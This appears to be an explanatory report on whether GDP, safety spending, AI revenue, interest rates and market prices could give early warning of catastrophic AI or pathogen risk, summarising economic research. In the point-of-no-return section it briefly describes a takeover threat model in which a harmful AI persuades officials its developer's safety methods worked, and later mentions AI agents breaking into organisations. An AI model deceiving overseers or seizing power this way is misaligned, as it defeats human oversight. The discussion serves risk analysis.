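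Ordinary ups and downs in the economy can hide a small acceleration in growth for a long time. Suppose yearly growth varies independently around its average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If AI added half a point to growth, economists would need about 35 years of data to distinguish the change from chance at the usual 95% confidence level. They would need about three years for an extra 2 points, and one year for an extra 15.

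Automation can show up in productivity figures when it doesn't show up in GDP. If output grows by 3% while people work 2% fewer hours, productivity rises by about 5%. But Growiec and Prettner note that productivity can stagnate or fall when a major new technology arrives, because companies have to reorganise their work before they benefit.

### Could a point of no return come first?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues that the date to watch is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but possibly through different abilities and with different delays, so there is no strong reason to expect the two at the same time.

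These figures might not reveal the danger, partly because AI could be dangerous before it is cheap enough to speed up the whole economy, which requires doing many jobs more cheaply than people. A single system that helped a political faction take power could be worth running at $1 million a day. That is $365 million a year, far too little to show up in world output.

Economic growth also takes time, because companies have to design products, test them and build factories. Kokotajlo thinks a political or military takeover could be quicker. An AI system with harmful aims might only need to persuade officials that its developer's safety methods had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Rival governments might also keep their best AI secret, in which case it would contribute little to the economy.

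Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent to show that power can shift long before output does, but cautions against relying heavily on the analogy. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up strongly until around 1850. The conquests were still visible to people who were watching something other than GDP.

Critics reply that every proxy is imperfect and that GDP is at least easy to measure. Kokotajlo prefers an imprecise definition of what matters to a precise definition of something else. That is reasonable for a definition, but a warning system needs figures that different people can agree on. Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of leading AI projects would be a much better proxy than GDP.

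A more serious objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a catastrophe, so we should see some extra growth before a catastrophe. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth might require AI to automate perhaps 30% of human tasks, and by then it might already be able to do at least one very dangerous thing. The 30% figure is illustrative, and nobody knows how early the dangerous abilities would appear.

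Faster growth would therefore be good evidence that AI had become powerful, but normal growth is weak evidence that the danger is distant. If half of all paths to a point of no return include a noticeable acceleration in growth, then seeing normal growth would only halve the odds that such a point is near.

### Why full automation might not raise measured growth

Philip Trammell argues in *The Ambiguous Economics of Full Automation* that even full automation might not speed up GDP growth, because people may start buying new goods. To calculate real growth, statisticians average the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by how much people spend on it.

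Suppose automation makes the output of all existing goods grow by 30% a year, but also makes possible a new good whose output grows by only 2%. If people like the new good so much that they spend 95% of their income on it, measured growth is

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%

This is close to ordinary growth, even though everyone may be much better off and the economy's ability to make the old goods has grown enormously. This extreme example shows that GDP growth does not directly measure what technology can do.

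When automation is only partial, the remaining human tasks can hold growth back. Jones and Tonetti find that automation makes growth accelerate remarkably slowly because of these "weak links". To see why, suppose an economy depends equally on machine tasks and human tasks, and each is a poor substitute for the other. One standard formula for output is then

output = 1 / (0.5 / M + 0.5 / H)

where M is the amount of work that machines do and H is the amount that people do, both starting at 1. If machine work increases a hundredfold and human work stays the same, output rises only from 1 to 1.98.

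*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* accepts that the slowest task determines long-run growth, but argues that partial automation could still cause a temporary surge. *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive* presents a model in which better automation lowers wages, people work less and total output can fall. Because AI could raise or lower GDP in these models, steady GDP cannot rule out a major advance in AI.

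### When two economies with the same GDP face different dangers

Trammell and Aschenbrenner put safety into a model of economic growth. Let A be the general level of technology, which sets how much a society could consume, and let x be the share of that potential consumption it actually enjoys. It gives up the rest for safety. Their simulation uses

hazard rate = k × A × x²

where k is a constant. Better technology raises the hazard rate, and safety measures lower it. Suppose technology doubles in two economies that start out identical, and only one of them starts to give up consumption for safety.

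| | Both at the start | Nothing given up | 30% given up for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology (A) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Share consumed (x) | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Consumption (A × x) | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Hazard rate (A × x²), relative to the start | 1 | 2 | 0.98 |
| GDP if the 30% pays for safety services | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GDP if the 30% is output lost to bans | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

The hazard rate doubles in one economy and barely changes in the other. If the safer economy spends 30% of its GDP on services such as pandemic detection, those services count as output, so the two economies have the same GDP. If it instead bans risky production, its GDP is 30% lower, and the GDP figures would show only that it is poorer.

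Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that societies will sacrifice more for safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The hazard rate can therefore rise and then fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after one that economists have proposed for pollution. In their simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at nearly 0.2% in about 25 years and then declines. Technology grows by 2% a year throughout. If all safety measures were paid services, GDP would also grow by 2% a year, both before and after the peak.

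In this simulation, the long-run share consumed falls by 1.2% a year, while consumption still grows by 0.8% a year and the hazard rate falls by 0.4% a year. The probability of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. This result depends on extra consumption losing its value quickly as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, catastrophe is eventually certain in the model, even under the best policy.

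In this model, faster growth immediately raises the hazard rate but shortens the time society spends in the dangerous period. If technology jumped ahead by ten years today, the chance of long-term survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

Other assumptions can reverse that result. If safety improves at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances, acceleration can make a catastrophe more likely. It can also add to total risk if the danger comes from developing new technologies and rises steeply with the speed of development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments respond optimally, though they acknowledge research finding that actual policy is far from optimal. A rise in GDP growth could therefore mean either higher or lower risk, depending on quantities that nobody has measured.

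### How much risk is growth worth?

Other economists start with an assumed level of risk and ask what society should do about it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the formula

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times the average American's yearly consumption. With a 1% risk of extinction and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so s is also about 1.8%.

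Jones's full model gives a much higher answer because it lets effectiveness depend on how much society spends. It assumes a 1% extinction risk at the end of ten years. It also assumes that spending could eliminate up to half of that risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of this avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

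When Jones varied the assumptions across 10 million simulations, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was very small or hard to reduce. None of the calculations includes the welfare of future generations. GDP is also an input to the model, so it provides no evidence about whether the assumed 1% risk is right.

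Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a government that cared about everyone's welfare would accept in return for faster growth. The table shows the highest probability of immediate extinction from AI that it would accept, if welfare in each future year counts for 3% less than in the year before. Risk aversion here measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

| Risk aversion | If AI raises growth to 5% a year | If AI raises growth to 30% a year |
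|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

With risk aversion at 1.5, raising growth from 5% to 30% makes people willing to accept only about 2.7 times as much risk. At 30% growth, lowering risk aversion from 1.5 to 1 makes them willing to accept about 160 times as much. When risk aversion is above 1, the welfare people can get from consumption has a ceiling, so even enormous growth cannot compensate for much risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, but warn that estimates based on individuals may not apply to humanity's survival.

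They also model an AI system that takes control of the economy and ignores the side effects of growth. In one version, the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, and humanity's expected survival time after the takeover is

√(π / (2 × ε × g))

where g is the growth rate and ε sets how strongly consumption affects the hazard rate. If ε is 0.001, expected survival is about 177 years at 5% growth and 72 years at 30%. Faster growth shortens survival here because nobody buys more safety as the economy expands, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that people do.

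*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) compares the benefits of faster science with the danger that it brings forward engineered pandemics. Clancy estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Leaving aside the risk that civilisation ends, the benefits outweigh the harm as long as new biological dangers kill less than about 0.15% of people a year, or roughly 12 million people in today's population.

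Clancy takes forecasts of the danger from a tournament in which 170 superforecasters and subject experts debated existential risks. The median superforecaster gave a 1.5% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2050, while the median expert gave 8%. Both groups' forecasts imply far fewer deaths than the 0.15% limit.

The groups disagree much more about extinction. Clancy calculates that the experts' estimate of the annual risk is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, faster science is a mistake under the experts' figures if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. Under the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Economic data can help estimate the benefits of science but cannot settle this disagreement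 about its dangers.

### Could statisticians track safety spending?

The hazard rate in these models depends on how much society gives up for safety, so it would make sense to measure that amount as regularly as GDP. The nearest existing figure is Toby Ord's estimate, cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. By comparison, spending 1% of US GDP, or about $300 billion, is justified in most simulations of Jones's model.

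Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the $100 million is a great underestimate of what society gives up. It leaves out consumption lost to regulation, and many measures that reduce smaller dangers also reduce existential risk. A hospital's infection ward, for example, treats ordinary patients but would also help in an engineered pandemic, so statisticians would have to decide how much of its budget to count.

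Lost consumption is even harder to measure because it appears in no budget. According to Jones, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic by limiting their economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In GDP figures, that sacrifice looks like an ordinary recession. If a developer withholds a dangerous model, the lost sales are also a cost of safety, but only the developer can estimate them.

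Broader data suggest that rich countries spend more on safety over time. Clancy notes that a rising share of research spending goes to health, and that the cost of complying with US health, safety and environmental rules has increased sharply since 1970. Most of this money protects people from familiar dangers, so these increases are weak evidence that anyone is spending more to prevent a catastrophe from AI or an engineered pathogen.

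A narrower account, covering only spending on protection, would be more practical. Governments could ask AI developers what they spend on safety research, testing and security, and ask DNA suppliers what they spend on screening orders. Health agencies could add their spending on disease surveillance. The total would measure how much is spent on protection but not how well it works. For example, it would not include the number of dangerous DNA orders that get through screening.

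Shifting resources away from capability research may also delay progress less than the size of the cut suggests. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for how a change in the share of resources devoted to research delays a capability milestone. Suppose total resources double every year and progress is proportional to the resources spent on research. If a milestone would take three years at full speed, halving research's share delays it by only about 11 months, because the growth in total resources soon makes up for the cut.

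### AI revenue, investment and adoption

Figures for the AI industry should change before GDP does, because the rest of the economy doesn't dilute them. The 2026 revenue figures below are uncertain because they come from Axios and Reuters reports that relied on unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware reported the investment plans, McKinsey surveyed companies for *The state of AI in 2026*, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cites the census figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

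| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Over $20 billion (2025) | Nearly $70 billion (September 2026) |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | | Over $65 billion (July 2026) |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $410 billion (2025) | About $725 billion (planned for 2026) |
| Companies with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
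| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) |
| US firms using AI, from a census survey | 18% | 22% (eight months later) |

Capital spending gives the earliest warning of the three, since companies have to build data centres before they can train or run models. But it is a less direct measure than training compute, because the total includes spending on ordinary cloud computing, and a company might use its new chips to serve customers instead of training a more capable model.

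This investment also makes GDP growth harder to interpret. The planned $725 billion equals more than 2% of US GDP. Some of it will be spent abroad or on imported chips, which does not add to US output, but the rest raises GDP before the new data centres start operating. Faster growth could therefore reflect a construction boom rather than more productive AI.

Revenue is better evidence that AI is useful, because customers have chosen to pay for it. But it can understate how quickly use is growing when prices are falling. At the slow end of Epoch AI's range, the price of a given task falls to a ninth of its previous level in a year. If revenue triples over that year, customers are buying 27 times as much work. The actual increase may be smaller, because customers often switch to newer and more expensive models.

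Revenue also excludes some of the most important uses, and the most dangerous capabilities may bring in the least money. No customer pays for the research Claude does inside Anthropic, even though it could speed up the development of more dangerous models. A developer that lets only a few testers use a model's hacking abilities will earn little from those abilities.

The combined reported revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic equal roughly 0.1% of world output. By the time revenue reached that level, AI agents had broken into several real organisations. The break-ins were far from a point of no return, but they support Kokotajlo's narrower claim that AI can do harm before it has much effect on the world economy.

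Adoption is the slowest of these signals because it depends on how quickly organisations change. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Testing, approval and customer demand probably limited the gains, as weak links do in the growth models. An attacker who needs only one working piece of malicious software faces fewer of these delays, so slow adoption by companies offers little reassurance about misuse.

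Economic figures are even less useful for engineered pathogens. Sales of synthetic DNA in the United States equal about 0.005% of GDP, and a single dangerous order would be too small to show up even in the industry's total.

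## What do interest rates and market prices reveal?

Interest rates and share prices depend on what investors expect, so they could change years before economic output does. Interest rates in late 2026 suggest that investors as a group are far from certain that AI will transform the economy, or end humanity, within 30 years. But rates cannot show whether the yearly risk of extinction is 0.02% or 0.2%, because ordinary financial news can move rates by more than that difference within a week.

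### How growth and danger both raise interest rates

The price of a 30-year bond depends on how much people value money they will receive in 30 years, so it changes as soon as they revise their view of the future, whereas GDP measures what an economy has already produced. The relevant figure is the real interest rate, which is the return on a safe loan after inflation. Yields on the US government's inflation-linked bonds (TIPS), meaning the annual returns implied by their prices, measure this rate fairly directly because the bonds' payments rise with consumer prices.

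People save so that they can spend more later. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save, because extra money will matter less then. Someone who expects to be dead by then also has less reason to save. If everyone saves less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

To put this in symbols, suppose people's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what they consume, so that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Someone who consumes C this year gives up 1/C in satisfaction by saving a dollar. Next year the saver gets back 1 + r dollars, where r is the real interest rate. If consumption grows at a rate g, each of those dollars is worth 1 / [C × (1 + g)]. The saver also discounts the future for impatience, ρ, and survives to spend the money with probability 1 − h, where h is the yearly hazard of death for everyone.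 People save until the cost equals the benefit:

1/C = (1 − h) × (1 + r) / [(1 + ρ) × C × (1 + g)]

C cancels out, and for small rates the equation becomes approximately

r = ρ + g + h

This creates an identification problem, because the same interest rate can result from very different expectations. If ρ is 1%, growth of 4% with no hazard gives an interest rate of 5%. Growth of 2% with a hazard of 2% a year also gives 5%, but humanity would then have a 55% chance of surviving 30 years.

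Uncertainty about growth makes the problem worse, because people save more when they are unsure how well off they will be. With logarithmic utility, this lowers the interest rate by half the variance of growth. If investors came to believe that growth had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the rate would fall by 2 points, enough to hide a 2% hazard.

A catastrophe that leaves most people alive can lower the interest rate. Suppose a pandemic has a 0.2% chance each year of killing a tenth of the population and halving the survivors' consumption, while government bonds still pay in full. Because survivors would badly need the money, people would save more beforehand, lowering the rate by about 0.16 percentage points. An extinction risk of the same probability would raise it by 0.2 percentage points.

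### The argument from low rates

In a January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), defines transformative AI as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. With a pure rate of time preference (ρ) of 1%, growth of 30% implies a real interest rate of 31%. Extinction risk would also push rates up, so low rates are evidence against both outcomes.

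The argument requires that expected growth raises interest rates, which earlier research had often failed to find. Chow and colleagues attribute this to measurement, because most researchers had estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which can be misleading when inflation is changing quickly. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. But these periods overlap heavily. The US data began in 1999, so by 2022 they covered only one non-overlapping 20-year period.

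They also used professional forecasts from 89 countries, calculating real interest rates by subtracting expected inflation and the risk of government default from ordinary bond yields. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth, and rose when growth forecasts rose. This is better evidence, but no growth forecast in the data was close to 30%, so the prediction for transformative AI is a large extrapolation.

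Rates have risen since then. In March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but Halperin considered it within historical norms. By 23 November it was 3.19%, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). If ρ is 1%, growth and hazard together account for about 2.2%, but the rate alone can't distinguish a hazard of 0.2% with growth of 2% from no hazard with growth of 2.2%.

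Halperin describes the interest-rate test as a "simple gut check" that could detect expected growth of 10% or 30% but would not reliably detect 5%. The test is also weak when investors consider a dramatic outcome possible but unlikely, because a bond's price averages the value of its repayment across the futures they consider possible. In the table, the 30-year rate is 2% if nothing unusual happens. The other columns show how the rate changes if investors assign some probability to 30% growth beginning in 20 years, or to extinction before the bond pays out.

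| Probability investors assign | 30-year rate if the risk is explosive growth | 30-year rate if the risk is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 9.7% |

A one-in-five chance of either outcome raises the rate by only about 0.7 points. The two columns are similar because repayment is worth almost nothing to people who have become enormously rich and nothing to people who have died. November's rate of 3.19% would fit a chance of roughly 30% if the ordinary rate were 2%, or no chance if the ordinary rate were 3.19%, and nobody knows the ordinary rate precisely enough to choose between them.

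### Bond yields around AI releases

A more direct approach is to see how bond yields move when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured the change in US government bond yields from 15 or 30 trading days before each release to the same number of days after it, then compared these changes with those around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates.

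Yields fell on average, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the fall remained statistically significant with the 15-day windows (P = 0.039) but not with the 30-day windows (P = 0.13).

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and showed no clear change around the other 13, where it moved later. Yields therefore seem to fall with good news about AI progress, whereas the simple growth argument predicts that they would rise.

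The pattern held in a partial test on new data. An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, circulated in 2025, covered releases in 2023 and 2024. When they added the 2025 releases, yields again fell around those that brought forecasts forward, although one year has too few releases for a precise estimate.

If interest rates follow a formula like the one above, investors must have responded to the average release by cutting either their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an "extreme outcome" by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the cuts to that chance would add up to 2.93 percentage points. Investors would therefore have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, which implies a chance of almost 60% that an extreme outcome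 happens within 30 years. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

Bond prices can rule out the simple explanation that only the chance of an extreme outcome changed. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds both worthless, so a change in its probability should move their prices in the same proportion. But ordinary long-term bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors also began to expect lower inflation. This comparison cannot measure how much of the remaining change came from beliefs about extinction.

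Several other mechanisms could make yields fall even if investors expected faster growth:

- AI might enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds become poorer. In a model by Caleb Maresca, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.
- Rich households save a larger share of their income, so gains that go mainly to them could increase the supply of savings.
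- Faster growth would bring in more tax and make US government debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against a US default, which counts somewhat against this.

Even the direction of the effect depends on the type of model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

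Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, estimated that the US natural rate, the real interest rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have faded, had risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. To test whether AI news could explain the rise, they measured changes in three-day windows around 26 AI release dates, and found that the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. This supports the direction that Andrews and Farboodi found, but it is not independent confirmation because the two studies use nearly the same dates. The average fall was only about 0.01 points per release, roughly a tenth of the largest falls in Andrews and Farboodi's study, partly because Christensen and Rudebusch used shorter windows and a different measure of interest rates.

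### Why rates might not reflect the danger

No financial claim pays out after extinction, so investors who foresee it can benefit only beforehand. They can borrow money and spend it, but few people can borrow large sums for decades without collateral. Otherwise, they can profit only if other investors come to share their view in time.

Suppose an investor borrows a 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment at the end, and sells it when the real rate is 3%. If the rate rises to 5% soon afterwards, the bond's price falls by about 44% and the investor can buy it back at a profit. But if the rate first falls to 2%, the price rises by about a third, and lenders may force the investor to close the trade at a loss. Most fund managers also could not hold the trade for 20 years while they waited for other investors to agree with them.

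Some people might not save less even if they took the danger seriously. Savings are useful only in futures where they survive, so they might plan only for those futures, and interest rates would then understate the danger.

Interest rates also respond strongly to government borrowing. Christensen and Rudebusch cite an estimate that real long-term rates rise by about 0.25 percentage points when the projected US deficit grows by 1% of GDP. But they could attribute only about a fifth of the recent rise in the natural rate to news about government finances, and none to Federal Reserve meetings. Their study leaves most of the rise unexplained, so nobody can subtract these influences from the interest rate and treat the remainder as a measure of catastrophic risk.

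Monetary policy can still dominate short-term movements in real yields. Another German market report, also titled *US-Anleihen* (2026), reports that the 10-year real yield rose from 2.66% to 2.91% in four trading days in November 2026, as investors prepared for higher rates from the Federal Reserve. That rise of 0.25 percentage points is larger than the effect of a 0.2% hazard. On 19 November, the US government sold 10-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

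AI can also raise rates without anyone expecting a transformation. Halperin notes that AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which increases competition for savings. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a different effect, in which households compete to accumulate wealth before the technology arrives because their wealth will determine how much AI labour they control. One-year rates could reach 10–16% in this model. Maresca's two models predict opposite movements in rates because they make different assumptions about who gains from AI.

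In some cases interest rates would respond to the risk of extinction but not to growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the original argument on the grounds that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep extra spending valuable even as people get richer. Expected extinction would then still give people a reason to save less, but expected growth would not.

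### What share prices add

In the simplest version of the theory, share prices could solve the identification problem. Consider a share that pays a fixed fraction of everything people consume. Faster growth increases its future payments but, with logarithmic utility, makes each dollar of them less valuable in the same proportion. The two effects cancel, and its yearly payment divided by its price is

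dividend yield = ρ + h

Both of the economies described earlier have a 5% interest rate. With 4% growth and no hazard, the dividend yield would be 1%, so a share would cost 100 times its yearly dividend. With 2% growth and a 2% hazard, the yield would be 3%, and a share would cost about 33 times its yearly dividend. An observer could therefore distinguish faster growth from higher hazard by comparing shares with bonds.

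Real shares differ from this simple case because listed companies receive only part of the economy's income, and AI could greatly change that proportion. Investors also demand an extra return, which varies from year to year, for holding shares. The two effects of growth cancel only with logarithmic utility, so Chow and colleagues consider share prices much more ambiguous than interest rates.

Comparing companies might be more informative about AI's economic effects. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) predicts high prices for companies that own AI or supply what it needs, and low prices for those it can replace. But that pattern would show which companies investors expect to profit, and companies could profit with or without a catastrophe. Around the releases they studied, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 index of large US companies or in the share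 price of Nvidia, whose chips several AI developers use.

### Insurance, catastrophe bonds and prediction markets

An insurance premium is a more specific signal because the contract names the loss. If a company pays $20,000 a year for $1 million of insurance against an AI system's mistakes, the insurer probably thinks the yearly chance of a full claim is below 2%, since the premium also has to cover its costs and profit. Many such contracts could provide a useful record of small and medium-sized losses.

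Insurance premiums cannot reflect the risk of the largest losses because insurers could not pay for them. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, have capital of several hundred billion dollars. A million deaths would be $10 trillion in harm at the $10 million per life that US agencies use. Insurers limit their exposure by excluding events that could hit many customers at once, such as wars, and many excluded infectious diseases after COVID-19. A new exclusion for AI would be a sign that insurers feared many claims from one cause, but it would not provide an estimate of the probability because an exclusion has no price.

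Catastrophe bonds let insurers pass some large losses to investors, who receive extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If investors expect to lose 1% a year on a bond and demand 3 percentage points of extra interest, the other 2 points compensate them for taking the risk. The extra interest is therefore usually an upper limit on the expected yearly loss, as long as investors understand the disaster.

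In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds. The riskier part paid about 11 percentage points above a standard interest rate. COVID-19 triggered a payout in April 2020, after the disease had spread around the world. The payout conditions involved thousands of deaths rather than millions, so even a perfectly accurate price would have measured the risk of an event much smaller than a global catastrophe.

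Prediction markets can offer contracts on almost any event. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens by a given date, so a price of 20 cents suggests a probability of about 20%. Sarma and colleagues report that such markets forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence in the 2030s. But a contract on human extinction should be worth nothing, however likely extinction is, because no buyer would be alive to spend the winnings.

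Prices of decades-long contracts on survivable catastrophes can reveal little about the risk if the market pays no interest on stakes. Suppose everyone agrees that a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening within 24 years, and safe bonds pay 5% a year. To match the bond return, a buyer would pay only 0.6 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens, and about 30 cents for one that pays $1 if it does not. Buying the second contract at 30 cents is equivalent to selling the first at 70 cents, so neither side has a reason to trade when the first contract's price is between 0.6 and 70 cents. For a one-year contract, that range narrows to between 1.9 and 6.7 cents. Paying interest on stakes would largely fix the problem.

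| Price | Largest loss it can usefully price | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term interest rates | Extinction, but only if investors think it fairly likely | Many other influences move rates |
| Share prices | Losses to particular companies or industries | Growth, profits and danger are hard to separate |
| Insurance premiums | Losses that insurers can afford to pay | Exclusions for widespread disasters |
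| Catastrophe and pandemic bonds | Usually up to hundreds of millions of dollars per bond | Payment depends on narrow conditions |
| Prediction markets | Events that leave traders alive and able to collect | Long waits and small stakes |

### How prices compare with physical indicators

Prices respond quickly to news, but they cannot reflect information that no trader has. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release, possibly because outside experts already had access to some of the models. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. A developer knows how much training compute it plans to use well before outsiders get access. Similarly, a DNA supplier can detect a suspicious order on the day it arrives, but investors would probably learn of it only if an attack followed or the authorities announced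 an arrest.

Physical indicators are also much better at identifying the source of danger. A fall in the share of DNA orders that suppliers screen points to a particular weakness. A high score on a hacking test points to a particular model. But a higher interest rate could reflect AI, a pathogen, faster growth or a larger government deficit. Insurance and prediction contracts can be written for a specific danger, but only if the losses can be priced.

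One clear advantage of interest rates is that an AI developer cannot easily manipulate them. The US government bond market is worth trillions of dollars, and a company would lose money trying to hold bond prices away from what other investors thought the bonds were worth. A developer has much more control over its own test results and incident reports. Small prediction markets lack this protection, because a company that wanted its technology to look safe could push down the price of a disaster contract for far less than it would cost to make the technology safer.
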